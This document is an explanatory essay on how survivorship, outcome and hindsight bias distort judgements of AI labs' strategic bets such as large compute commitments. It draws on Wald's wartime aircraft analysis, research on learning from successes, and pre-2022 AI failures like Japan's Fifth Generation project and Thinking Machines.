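# Judging AI labs' strategic bets when only the successes are visible

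## What counts as a strategic bet, and what outsiders can see of it

An AI lab is a company or institute that develops advanced AI models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Labs commit very large sums to one direction years before they learn whether it was the right one. Investors, regulators and voters have to judge whether the risk was wise, and the easiest way is to look at who is winning. In June 2026 Axios, in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, put Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, at the front of the AI "race", "thanks largely to its early focus on enterprise customers". That explanation may well be correct, but it starts with the lead and looks back for the choice behind it, so it would leave out any lab that also went after business customers early and got nowhere.

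### Strategic bets

A strategic bet is a costly, hard-to-reverse choice of direction that a lab makes before anyone knows whether it will succeed. This definition draws on research on business strategy. Van den Steen (2013), in *A Formal Theory of Strategy*, describes strategy as the smallest set of core choices that guides all the others, and examines how commitment, irreversibility and uncertainty make a decision strategic. Leiblein, Reuer and Zenger (2018) stress that such decisions are tied to a firm's other decisions, to what other firms do, and to later choices. For example, signing for a data centre partly determines how large a model a lab can train in two years and how much it will have to sell, whereas a price change can be reversed within days.

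Anthropic's purchases of compute are a current example. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test or run AI models, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two, so the company has to guess future demand when it buys. Annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of the year and had been growing tenfold annually. Two more years of that growth would bring it to $1 trillion. Amodei said that if he bought $1 trillion a year of compute on that assumption and revenue came in at $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He therefore bought less and accepted the risk of having too little compute to serve customers.

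He still bought a lot of compute. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts $630 billion of compute contracts in the company's S-1, the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. Contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel, even if it doesn't use the capacity, make up 70% of that total. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the same filing, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion.

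Three kinds of strategic bet recur in arguments about AI labs. The first is scaling early, which means paying for much bigger training runs before there is good evidence that the result will work or sell. A training run is one complete process of fitting a model to large amounts of data, in which the developer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its output improves. The final run produces the model that the lab releases. Bigger runs have tended to give better models, but each further step of improvement multiplies the compute required. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for data centres and chips in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Lenders put up much of the money before revenue jumped.

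In an open-weight release, a lab publishes a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify it. The alternative is to keep the parameters on the lab's own servers and sell access. A lab can stop selling access, but it cannot call back copies that people have already downloaded, so an open-weight release is perhaps the least reversible choice of all. Epoch AI notes that billions of people could use an open model that runs on a personal computer.

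Racing means speeding up development or release mainly to stay ahead of rivals. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that is the main motive, since a lab that releases early because customers are waiting looks much the same. Sometimes the motive is visible. When Amodei doubted that $1 trillion of compute a year would bring much more than $300 billion, his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that it would if a competitor was buying a trillion. On Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI, and would slow down only if the whole industry did.

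### What "it paid off" can mean

Praise for a winner tends to mix up four things: the result, the quality of the decision given what the people making it could have known at the time, the luck involved, and the effect on everyone else, who may have carried part of the risk without being asked. Luck here means the part of the result that neither skill nor foresight produced. Nextgov's *Good decision, bad outcome* (2022) gives the example of a drunk driver who gets home safely. The result was fine, but the decision was terrible, the driver avoided a crash by luck, and other people on the road bore some of the danger.

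When the odds of a gamble are known, we can compare the quality of a decision with its result exactly. Suppose Ann and Ben each bet $100 on the same roll of a die. Ann gets $150 back unless the die comes up six, and Ben gets $300 back only if it does.

- Ann's average return is 5/6 × $150 = $125, a gain of $25 on her stake.
- Ben's average return is 1/6 × $300 = $50, a loss of $50 on his.

Ann made the good bet and Ben the bad one. But one time in six the die shows a six, Ann loses her whole stake, and Ben comes out $200 ahead, four times the most Ann could have won. Anyone who then asked the winner for advice would get bad advice. Poker players call judging a hand by its result "resulting", and the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) notes that they use the word as a criticism.

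Real bets are more complicated in at least two ways. First, a favourable average is not enough if losing would ruin the player. Had Ann staked her rent, the 1-in-6 chance of losing it might have outweighed the $25, and Amodei's worry about bankruptcy is similar. Second, Ann knew her odds, whereas a lab has to estimate them, so the quality of its decision depends partly on how carefully it made the estimate and what it could easily have found out beforehand. The National Academies guide, written for transport agencies, also counts room to change course when new information arrives as a mark of a good decision. Strategic bets by definition leave little such room, though a lab can keep some. Anthropic's ability to cancel 30% of its contracts therefore has some value, even if it never cancels any.

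### Three measures of success

Even the result is hard to judge without specifying the kind of success. Commercial success covers revenue, profit, market value and survival. Technical success means that the choice produced the capability or knowledge the lab was after. A choice can also be judged by the lab's stated mission or, more broadly, by the public good, meaning whether it left people outside the company better or worse off. A lab may meet its own stated mission and still do harm in other people's judgment.

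Anthropic's bet on compute scores differently on each. It looks like a commercial success. In November 2026 the company raised $81.34 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, as reported in Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026), and its revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.24 billion, up about 1,200% on a year earlier. The same report gives a net loss of $104 billion, which mostly doesn't reflect financial trouble. Tully traces the bulk of the loss for the first half of the year, $80 billion, to convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares and that add to the reported loss as the company's value rises. Without that charge and some others, including pay in shares, Anthropic made an operating profit of $1.62 billion in those six months.

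It is also early to judge commercial success. Anthropic still has to pay for most of the compute it has contracted, and Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers, unlike Anthropic, are free to leave.

Profit is a poor guide to an AI lab's judgement, because a profitable year may mean only that the lab's forecast of demand was too low. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a lab has to buy data centres before it knows what demand will be, so it makes a profit when it has underestimated demand and a loss when it has overestimated it. In his example, a lab spends $100 billion a year on compute and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If demand is lower than expected, the idle chips go to research and the profit shrinks or disappears. If demand is higher, less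 compute is left for research and the profit grows. He offered this as a toy model, but it doesn't favour any particular lab, which is some reason to take it seriously.

The technical results are more mixed. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, which Mowshowitz calls slow by the company's standards and attributes partly to a period when its models were less useful relative to competitors' models. This technically weak quarter came just before a record share sale.

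Anthropic warns investors in its S-1 filing that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Many of the people with the most at stake in the bet have never bought shares. Revenue figures don't show whether Anthropic's growth has increased or reduced these risks, so we can't yet judge whether the bet has served the company's mission.

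### Three biases

A medical case can help distinguish three errors of judgement that are easy to confuse here. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students the case of a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate.

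- Survivorship bias is drawing conclusions only from cases that passed a selection, as someone would who asked only the patients who left hospital alive how safe the operation is.
- Outcome bias is rating a decision by its result beyond what the result reveals about the decision, as someone would who thought worse of this physician because the man died, while accepting that the risk was 8%.
- Hindsight bias is believing, once the result is known, that it was more predictable than it was, as someone would who came away from the man's death sure that the risk had plainly been far above 8%.

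The experiment tested for outcome bias. On a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), the students gave the physician's decision an average of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Each student rated both versions, which were some way apart in the questionnaire, and the physician had the same information in both. Twenty students is a small sample, but in six of the seven matched pairs of cases, more students gave the higher rating to the version that ended well than to the one that ended badly.

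The organisational researcher Jerker Denrell, whose work Krakovsky (2004) describes, observes that people call a business decision visionary when it ends well and reckless when it ends badly, even where the behaviour was essentially the same. Current coverage of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, may show something like this. OpenAI made a similar bet, committing to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple the year before, by Epoch AI's count. Its annualized revenue then stalled. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, calls Anthropic's operation "leaner" and OpenAI's approach "scattershot". Those may be fair descriptions of how the two companies behaved all along, which we could test by checking whether anyone used them before the revenue figures diverged.

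### What outsiders see

Outsiders normally see released models, revenue and founders' accounts. Released models are reliable but limited evidence, because anyone can try them. Revenue is less reliable, particularly while a company is private. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) gave OpenAI's operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 as just over $10.9 billion. Three weeks later, the same writer gave $13.5 billion for "last quarter". Both figures came via the *Wall Street Journal*.

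Founders' accounts need the most care. Amodei said he had the impression that some rival companies "have not written down the spreadsheet" and were spending without understanding the risk. He may be right, but he competes with them. His account of his own purchases is better evidence, mainly because he gave it in February, before the year's revenue was in. Later readers can check his reasoning against what he could have known then, which they can't do when a founder explains a winning choice only after it has won.

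Outsiders don't see most abandoned training runs. According to Epoch AI, developers carry out smaller experimental runs, often called "derisking runs", before a final one. They also train models they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of the spending goes to this unseen work.

| Company | Spending on research compute | Share that went to final runs |
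|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The estimates have wide margins of error, and the remainder is not all failure. It includes basic research, generating synthetic training data, and experiments that were useful because they ruled something out. But outsiders can't tell how the remainder is divided. Denain and Wu could make the estimate for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, only because both had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

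Voluntary disclosure has been getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives developers an average score of 40 out of 100 for how much they reveal, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the drop may come from new indicators and newly added companies. Specific lapses are easier to interpret. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, points out, for example, that Meta published no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4.

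Outsiders see even less of the options a lab rejected. Whether a choice was good depends on the alternatives, and a lab seldom has a reason to publish the plan it turned down. The psychologists Baron and Hershey accept that someone who knows little about what a decision-maker knew may reasonably treat the result as a clue to how good the decision was, and outsiders are usually in that position with AI labs. But results are weaker evidence if only the good ones are reported, and good results rarely attract much scrutiny. Baron and Hershey remark that governments do not usually set up inquiries into policies that turned out well. Amstat News (2026), a magazine for statisticians, argues that "good outcomes deserve the same audit as bad ones", since people will repeat a shaky process that happened to work.

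In Krakovsky's account, Denrell points out that a company whose strategy fails either goes out of business or changes its approach, and in both cases information about the failed strategy becomes scarce.

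## Survivorship bias and the failures nobody counts

Failed strategies are often missing from the record because they failed, and this produces survivorship bias. If cases were missing at random, the smaller sample would give the same answer with less precision. The best-known attempt to correct for survivorship bias dates from the Second World War, and its arithmetic shows exactly what information a correction needs.

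### Wald's missing planes

Abraham Wald was a mathematician in Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, which worked for the US military. Around 1943 he wrote eight memoranda, which the Center for Naval Analyses reprinted as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980). He wanted to know how likely a plane was to go down when enemy fire hit it, but holes could be counted only in the planes that came back.

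In the popular story, officers want to armour the parts of returning planes with the most holes, and Wald tells them to armour the parts without holes. Casselman checked the sources for *The Legend of Abraham Wald* and found very little evidence for the dramatic parts. He learned of a note by W. Allen Wallis, who chronicled the work of Wald's group, recalling that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits. Casselman also writes that Wald said nothing about what the military should do. That is slightly too strong, since Wald suggests in the last memorandum that its results be used as "guides for locating protective armor". The memoranda only just survived. Wallis found them in a box when he moved house, and the colleague who went through the box saved only Wald's papers.

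Wald's first numerical example has 400 planes. Of these, 320 return without a hit, 32 with one hit, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. That makes 380, so 20 never return. Wald assumes that enemy fire brought down all 20 and that a plane has the same chance, q, of surviving each hit, however many it has already taken.

The 32 planes that came back with one hit are then a fraction q of all the planes that took one hit, so 32/q planes took one. A plane with two hits had to survive both, which has a chance of q², so 20/q² planes took two, and so on. (To make this exact, Wald imagines the enemy firing dummy bullets, so that every plane stays in the air long enough to collect all the hits coming to it.) The numbers must add up to 80, because 400 planes set out and 320 escaped untouched:

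32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

Dividing everything by 400 gives the equation in Wald's form:

0.08/q + 0.05/q² + 0.01/q³ + 0.005/q⁴ + 0.005/q⁵ = 0.20

The only value of q between 0 and 1 that fits is about 0.85, so a hit brings down a plane about 15% of the time. Substituting this value into the separate terms gives an estimate of what happened to the planes nobody could inspect.

| Hits | Planes that returned | Estimated planes with that many hits | Estimated losses |
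|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 37.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 27.6 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 60 | 80 | 20 |

Someone who looked only at the returning planes would have formed a very different impression, because none of their 102 hits had brought down a plane.

The correction depends on knowing that 400 planes set out. This is the denominator, the number who took the risk, including those who failed. Suppose the same 380 planes land with the same holes, but nobody recorded how many departed. If 380 had left, none were lost and hits are harmless. If 500 had left, the right-hand side of the first equation becomes 180, q falls to about 0.58, and a hit is fatal 42% of the time. We couldn't tell which is true by inspecting the returning planes, however carefully. Outsiders judging AI labs are often in this position because they have no log of the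 training runs that labs started and abandoned.

Wald's fifth memorandum deals with the question in the popular story, which is where a plane is most vulnerable. In a new example, 359 of 400 planes return with 202 hits between them. The fuselage has 78 of the hits and the engines only 39, so the fuselage seems to need the armour. But the engines make up 27% of the plane's exposed area and have only 19% of the hits, while the fuselage makes up 35% of the area and has 39% of the hits. If enemy fire spreads evenly over the plane, some engine hits are missing, and they are missing because those planes crashed. Wald divides each part's share of the observed hits by its share of the area and multiplies by the overall chance of surviving a hit, which is again 0.85:

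- Engines: 0.193/0.269 × 0.85 = 0.61, so a hit is fatal 39% of the time.
- Fuselage: 0.386/0.346 × 0.85 = 0.95, so a hit is fatal 5% of the time.

For this step Wald needed to know how hits were spread over the plane, as well as how many planes had left. He proved that returning planes alone cannot show both where hits fall and how deadly they are. If every hole is in one part of the plane, perhaps the enemy never hits the other part, or perhaps a hit there is always fatal. Similarly, if no leading AI lab uses a certain approach, perhaps nobody tried it, or perhaps it caused every lab that tried it to fail. The difference matters because an untried approach might be worth trying, but a list of leading labs can't show which explanation is right.

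### Why bold bets look good among survivors

Unlike Wald's pilots, who did not choose how many hits to take, companies choose how much risk to run, and this predictably biases comparisons of survivors in favour of risky strategies. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, argues that risky practices can appear to improve performance among surviving organisations even when they have no relation to performance in the full population. As he explained to Krakovsky, firms with risky strategies tend to do either very well or very badly, while firms with conservative ones end up near the average. Once the worst results drop out of sight, the risky firms still visible are the ones that did very well.

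To see the size of the effect, suppose 100 ventures start, 50 bold and 50 cautious, and any that fail are worth nothing.

| | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Ventures started | 50 | 50 |
| Survivors | 5 (10%) | 25 (50%) |
| Value of each survivor | $50 million | $10 million |
| Total value | $250 million | $250 million |
| Average over all ventures started | $5 million | $5 million |
| Average over survivors | $50 million | $10 million |

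Counting the failures, the bold and cautious strategies are worth exactly the same on average. But someone who sees only the 30 survivors will find that the bold companies are worth five times as much as the cautious ones, and that the five most valuable companies were all bold.

If only three of the bold ventures survive instead of five, boldness becomes the worse bet, averaging $3 million against $5 million. But the visible averages are still $50 million and $10 million, and bold companies still hold all the top places. The number of bold failures could double or triple without changing either visible average.

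Denrell likewise concludes that, among survivors, firms that concentrate their resources will look better than firms that spread them, even if concentration brings no advantage overall. Most strategic bets are concentrated, so we should expect them to look better in the visible record than they are. He also concludes that "unreliable, uninformed practices" will look superior to reliable, informed ones, presumably because guesswork produces more varied results than careful work. If so, some of the surviving labs may not have thought carefully about the risk.

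We would see bold AI labs at the top whether or not they do better on average than cautious ones, so seeing them there is poor evidence that boldness improves average results. This argument is theoretical, and it doesn't rule out that bold labs do better, perhaps much better.

The same doubt applies to personal qualities. Denrell told Krakovsky that the idea came to him at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker described them as unusually persistent and good at winning support from sceptics. Denrell thought these qualities were also necessary "in order to fail spectacularly". A founder who gives up easily or can't persuade anyone to invest won't lose much of other people's money.

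Competition can make the surviving companies more skilful than the rest for a while by removing weaker ones. But in a simple model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), the average skill of survivors first rises and then falls as selection continues.

### "The leading labs all did it"

Anthropic and OpenAI both committed themselves to enormous amounts of compute well ahead of the revenue to pay for it. It is tempting to infer that this is how a lab gets ahead. The general form of the inference is "the leading labs all did X, so X works", and it needs three premises:

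1. The leading labs all did X.
2. Labs that did X did better, counting the failures, than labs that did not.
3. X made the difference, and not something else those labs shared, such as rich backers.

People usually check only what the leading labs did, and they are often right about that. They also need to show that labs that did X did better than labs that didn't, counting the failures. In the invented example this is false, because the bold ventures did no better on average. It may be true of real labs, but a list of leaders is hardly any evidence for it, because the list omits every lab that did X and went under. Denrell illustrates this gap for his students by pointing out that all successful executives brush their teeth. Even a sound comparison wouldn't establish that X caused the difference, which requires a separate argument about what would have happened without X.

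It is sometimes possible to make part of the comparison without tracing every failure. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for reversing conditional probabilities, to show that

P(success | X) > P(success | not X) exactly when P(X | success) > P(X).

Success is more likely with X than without it if X is more common among the successes than among everyone who started. To check this, we need a representative sample of successes and the share of all starters who did X, but we don't need to know how each starter fared. Toothbrushing fails this test because nearly all starters do it.

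Applying the rule to the 100 ventures gives different results for survival and for very large success. Half of the starters were bold, but only 5 of the 30 survivors (17%) were, so boldness made survival less likely. All five of the most valuable companies were bold, so boldness made a very large success more likely. Boldness is therefore a good choice for a founder who cares only about reaching the top, but a bad one for a founder who mainly wants to stay in business. It is safer to decide which kind of success matters before looking at who is in the lead.

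The share of starters who did X can be hard to determine. Lifchits and colleagues give the example of founders who dropped out of college. An article found through a quick online search reported that 57% of US students had not finished after six years, but only 33% had dropped out entirely. The dropout rate was 43% at community colleges and 2% at Harvard. If 30% of successful founders were dropouts, dropouts would be slightly underrepresented compared with the national rate but heavily overrepresented compared with Harvard's. "Scaled early" is at least as hard to define as "dropped out", so a lab's admirers can usually choose a definition that supports their view.

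### Selecting cases by their outcome

Business writers often begin with a group of successful companies and look for what they have in common. *Good to Great*, a 2001 bestseller, examined 11 "great" companies and identified seven shared characteristics. Social scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, or choosing cases by the result the study is supposed to explain. Krakovsky reports that when Denrell asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had also studied failures, they said no, because they were interested in success.

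Lifchits and colleagues point out that such writers usually also pick, from a company's countless features, the few that suit the story. In their illustration, four out of five hand-picked successes share a feature, but only six of all 17 successes have it. Once the failures are included, the feature is associated more with failure than with success. A writer covering three or four AI labs could easily make the same mistake, because the labs will have dozens of things in common, and some of those would look like the reason for their success to anyone searching for one.

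Warning readers about the selection does not seem to protect them. Lifchits and colleagues recruited people online and showed two groups the same five start-ups, all of which had reached a value of $1 billion. Each company had one founder who had graduated from college and one who had dropped out, so the researchers named only the graduates to one group and only the dropouts to the other. A third group saw no examples. The participants then bet on whether an unnamed graduate or dropout was more likely to found a billion-dollar company, with a $1 bonus if their founder succeeded. The main analysis covered 1,317 people, all of whom had correctly answered questions about how one-sided the examples were.

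| Examples shown | Bet on the graduate | At least "fairly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 87% | 85% |
| None | 47% | 74% |
| Dropouts | 32% | 78% |

The researchers accept that a forced choice between two founders may inflate the effect, because a slight change of mind can reverse a bet. People who had seen no examples were also nearly as confident as the others, so the examples mostly changed what people believed, not how sure they were. Even so, 55 percentage points is a very large gap to get from showing people five names with no argument. Magazine profiles of successful founders give readers many more reasons to be impressed, and those readers are rarely asked to confirm that the sample is biased.

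Writers who want to be fair often include a few famous failures. These can refute the claim that a strategy always succeeds, but they can't show how often it does. For example, Denrell mentions Kodak and Xerox as companies that concentrated on one product and did badly over time, so focus doesn't always succeed. Failures become famous because they were expensive or sudden, or had a well-known founder, and nobody knows how many obscure failures there are for each famous one. If we add five famous failures to the five bold survivors in the invented example, the survival rate appears to be 50%, when it is really 10%.

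A random sample of failures works much better. Lifchits and colleagues describe a method that King and Zeng set out in 2001 for rare outcomes: keep all the successes, take a random sample of the failures, and correct for the share of failures sampled. Suppose we have a list of the 70 ventures that failed but don't know which were bold. We pick one in five at random and investigate only those 14. On average, nine will be bold and five cautious. Multiplying by five gives 45 bold failures and 25 cautious ones, and adding back the survivors gives the true survival rates of 10% for bold ventures and 50% for cautious ones. This takes fairly little work, but we need a complete list of failures to draw from, not just the ones people remember.

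### What survivors can still prove

If one lab trains a model that can do a certain task, that proves AI can do it, no matter how many other labs tried and failed. A regulator who wants to know whether a dangerous capability can exist therefore doesn't have to count the failed attempts. But an investor or a rival lab deciding whether to copy the method does have to count them, because they need to know how often it works.

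Rough limits on the denominator can also be enough. Suppose we know that five bold ventures succeeded and are worth $250 million in total, and that cautious ventures average $5 million. Boldness is then the better bet on average if fewer than 50 bold ventures started, and the worse one if more did. Showing that at least 80 started would therefore answer the question without an exact count. If we know only that between 30 and 100 started, the average is between $2.5 million and $8.3 million. That range is a better estimate than the visible average of $50 million, but we should admit that we don't know which strategy was better.

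Wald also used limits of this kind. Damage probably makes a plane more fragile, so he dropped the assumption that every hit is equally survivable. In one example, he assumed that each further hit was between 80% and 90% as survivable as the one before. This gave him a range instead of a single answer, with the chance of surviving two hits between 64% and 76% and the chance of surviving five between 9% and 15%. When he did not know how hits were spread over the plane, he found the worst case for one part by assuming that no other part was vulnerable, so that part accounted for all the losses. An outsider could similarly assume that every lab with an unknown fate made a given strategic bet and failed. If the bet still looks good under that assumption, survivorship bias does not explain why.

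Even a complete count leaves some uncertainty due to chance. For a mission of 500 planes, Wald calculates a 95% confidence interval for q of 0.80 to 0.91, which means that a hit might be fatal anywhere from 9% to 20% of the time. Far fewer than 500 labs have ever trained a leading AI model, so a full list of them, including failures, would remove the bias but still leave wide margins of error.

### When only failures attract notice

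People seem to miss failures in general, not only in business. *The Failure Gap* (Eskreis-Winkler, 2026) reports that the public underestimates how often things go wrong in more than 30 areas of life. For every five weapons that airport security misses, people think it misses one. *New psychology research shows people consistently underestimate how often things go wrong* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes how the researchers searched about 2.4 million news articles and found that failures got less coverage than their frequency justified. Participants underestimated failure even in competitive sport, where wins and losses have to balance. Their estimates improved when the researchers showed them reviews or headlines that reflected the real rate of failure, which suggests that missing information is a large part of the problem.

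However, the pattern weakened or reversed on subjects where people had begun to speak openly about failure, such as sexual misconduct after the #MeToo movement. So we can't assume that the public record makes a strategy look better than it is. Whether the strategy looks better or worse depends on which outcomes get reported, and that may differ between kinds of bet. The bankruptcy of a well-known AI company makes headlines, while a small lab that earns a steady profit from a cautious plan may get no coverage.

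Studying only failed labs is as misleading as studying only leading ones. Someone who had heard only about the 45 bold ventures that failed would conclude that boldness is ruinous, and would be as wrong as someone who had heard only about the five that succeeded and concluded that boldness works. Similarly, a study of failed labs might well find that nearly all of them spent heavily before they had any revenue, but the successful labs did too, so the finding wouldn't show that early spending caused the failures.

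## AI companies and programmes that failed before 2022

The best-documented failures in AI had governments or famous founders behind them, so they are not a random sample and can't show how often large strategic bets fail. They can still show whether failed companies and programmes had the qualities that people now credit for success. The seven below were all large strategic bets, and each had closed, been sold or missed its main aim by a wide margin by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

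| Bet | Years | Known cost | The idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–1992 | ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) | Parallel computers that reason by logic |
| Strategic Computing (US) | 1983–1993 | $1 billion | Chips, computers and AI software, all advanced together |
| Symbolics | 1980–1993 | Private capital | Computers built for the AI language Lisp |
| Thinking Machines | 1983–1994 | Private capital and military contracts | Computers with thousands of simple processors |
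| Cyc | From 1984 | About $200 million | Common sense written out by hand |
| IBM Watson Health | 2015–2022 | About $4 billion on acquisitions | AI combined with huge stores of medical data |
| Element AI | 2016–2020 | About $257 million raised | Deep-learning research sold to ordinary businesses |

### Japan's Fifth Generation and the American reply

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set out to build computers that would use many processors at once to run logic programs, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the ministry spent ¥54.15 billion over ten years and employed about 100 young engineers.

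The Japanese plan alarmed many in Congress more than the Soviet Union did, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the US response. Many specialists doubted that the plan would get anywhere, as the independent writer Gwern Branwen points out in *ARPA and SCI*. But American researchers had little reason to calm the politicians, because the Japanese project was, in Roland and Shiman's words, "a lever with which more funding could be pried loose".

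People still disagree about whether Japan's Fifth Generation project failed. Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* calls it a "disastrous failure" and says the ministry unveiled a machine in 1988, gave the software away, found few takers even in Japan and withdrew all its money in 1992. The claim about the money looks wrong, because in June 1993 Kahaner, an American observer in Tokyo, was describing a planned follow-on project (*Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*). Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, praises the project's contribution to Japanese industry and to the way Europe organises research. He had advised several governments on programmes of this type, so he knew the subject but was hardly neutral. He considered the plan itself the most valuable part, because it brought Japan's experts together, collected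 the best information from abroad and gave industry a shared view of the future. Those are real benefits, but it is odd to rank them first for a project that spent ten years building computers.

Defenders also argue that the project was basic research and that nobody should have expected products. If so, poor sales are weak evidence that it failed. The technical bet still failed, because logic programming did not become the basis of the next generation of computers or of AI.

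The American reply was the Strategic Computing programme, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. By DARPA's own accounts, it spent just over $1 billion trying to advance a whole field at once. Better chips would go into faster computers, which would run AI software to drive a robot vehicle, assist fighter pilots and help the navy manage battles. All three applications depended on expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules taken from human specialists. The best existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second, while DARPA promised systems with 30,000 rules that would apply 12,000 a second.

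This hope was reasonable in 1983. Expert systems were already earning money, and one that configured orders for the computer maker DEC reportedly saved it $40 million a year. But writing the rules could be slow. MYCIN, a well-known medical system of the 1970s, had taken 20 person-years to produce 475 rules. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take about 1,260 person-years, and a faster computer would not speed up getting knowledge out of experts. DARPA knew this was a problem and paid two companies to develop general-purpose tools for it.

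Within the agency, Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, thought it pointless to promise particular applications when nobody could predict the research. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, the agency's director, Robert Cooper, also understood the uncertainty but thought that Congress would pay only for something definite. So people later judged the programme by promises made partly to win funding.

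DARPA's Strategic Computing programme produced faster hardware but not the general expert system it had planned. Its robot vehicle could follow a road in good conditions, but had trouble with shadows, patches of asphalt and dirt tracked on by other vehicles. By the late 1980s DARPA was moving the money towards "high performance computing", which continued the work on fast machines without the goal of machine intelligence. Roland and Shiman write that only the accountants noticed when Strategic Computing ended in June 1993.

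The historians also show how a billion-dollar failure can nearly vanish from the record. DARPA had commissioned their history, but a new office director decided to cancel the contract, reasoning that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and an unfavourable one would help the agency's enemies. The historians never got full access to the files, and found better documents in former employees' attics and garages. According to them, DARPA's directors never mention the programme when they list the agency's successes for Congress.

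Several parts of the programme outlasted what War on the Rocks calls its "eventual collapse". The speech-recognition work met or exceeded its goals. A chip-making service called MOSIS turned students' and researchers' designs into working chips within about two months. DART, a planning program, helped the US military move supplies in the 1991 Gulf War, and some people say it justified everything the programme had spent on AI. DARPA's director at the time went further, claiming that DART had repaid 30 years of the agency's AI spending within months. Gwern remarks that this may reflect the cost of war and the state of military logistics as much as it reflects AI.

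Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme failed at its main aim but probably spent its money as well as any government research programme. Both judgements can be true, because DARPA deliberately chooses long shots and can't be judged by one of them. Roland and Shiman estimate that perhaps 85% of its attempts fail. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a harsher review of their book, Bowen contrasts the programme with the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee developed with almost no funding. But Bowen picked the web because it succeeded. A fair comparison would include the other projects of those years that had little funding, most of which are forgotten.

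### Lisp machines and Thinking Machines

In the early 1980s most American AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, which ran slowly on ordinary computers. Symbolics, which grew out of MIT's AI laboratory in 1980, sold machines designed to run Lisp. DARPA bought Lisp machines for its researchers just as the field was turning to general-purpose workstations, which were improving quickly. Symbolics' main rival, Lisp Machines Inc., went bankrupt in 1987, and Symbolics followed in 1993.

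Most of the money DARPA spent on machines went on ones that were obsolete within a couple of years, according to Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program*. The article argues that calling the purchases a mistake is probably unfair in hindsight, and that the judgement depends on whether the managers had considered this outcome and accepted the risk or were taken by surprise. That is the right way to judge the decision, but only the people involved can say which was the case.

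People still admired the software after its makers had lost their reputation. Gwern, who read the magazines of the period and tried the operating system himself, grew more impressed by the programming tools and less impressed by the AI. The general idea that AI would need its own hardware also proved right, but the specialised chips in today's data centres do the arithmetic of neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions or billions of numbers), which Symbolics did not design its machines to do.

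Thinking Machines Corporation (no relation to the Thinking Machines Lab founded in 2025) made a different bet on hardware, the Connection Machine, which its founder, Danny Hillis, had designed at MIT. It had up to 65,536 simple processors working at once, instead of the few very fast ones in a conventional supercomputer. Many experts doubted that such a machine could be useful. DARPA paid for its development and bought the resulting machines, and in March 1991 the company claimed the world speed record. An Intel machine, which DARPA had also funded, beat that record two months later.

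By 1993 these two suppliers had about two-thirds of the market for such computers, and competitors complained of favouritism. Government auditors found that DARPA had put too much emphasis on hardware while the software was still too primitive to make the machines useful. The agency removed the official responsible that August, and Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy a year later. The computers had proved very hard to program for most purposes. Roland and Shiman also report the explanation that years of DARPA support had sheltered the company from ordinary customers.

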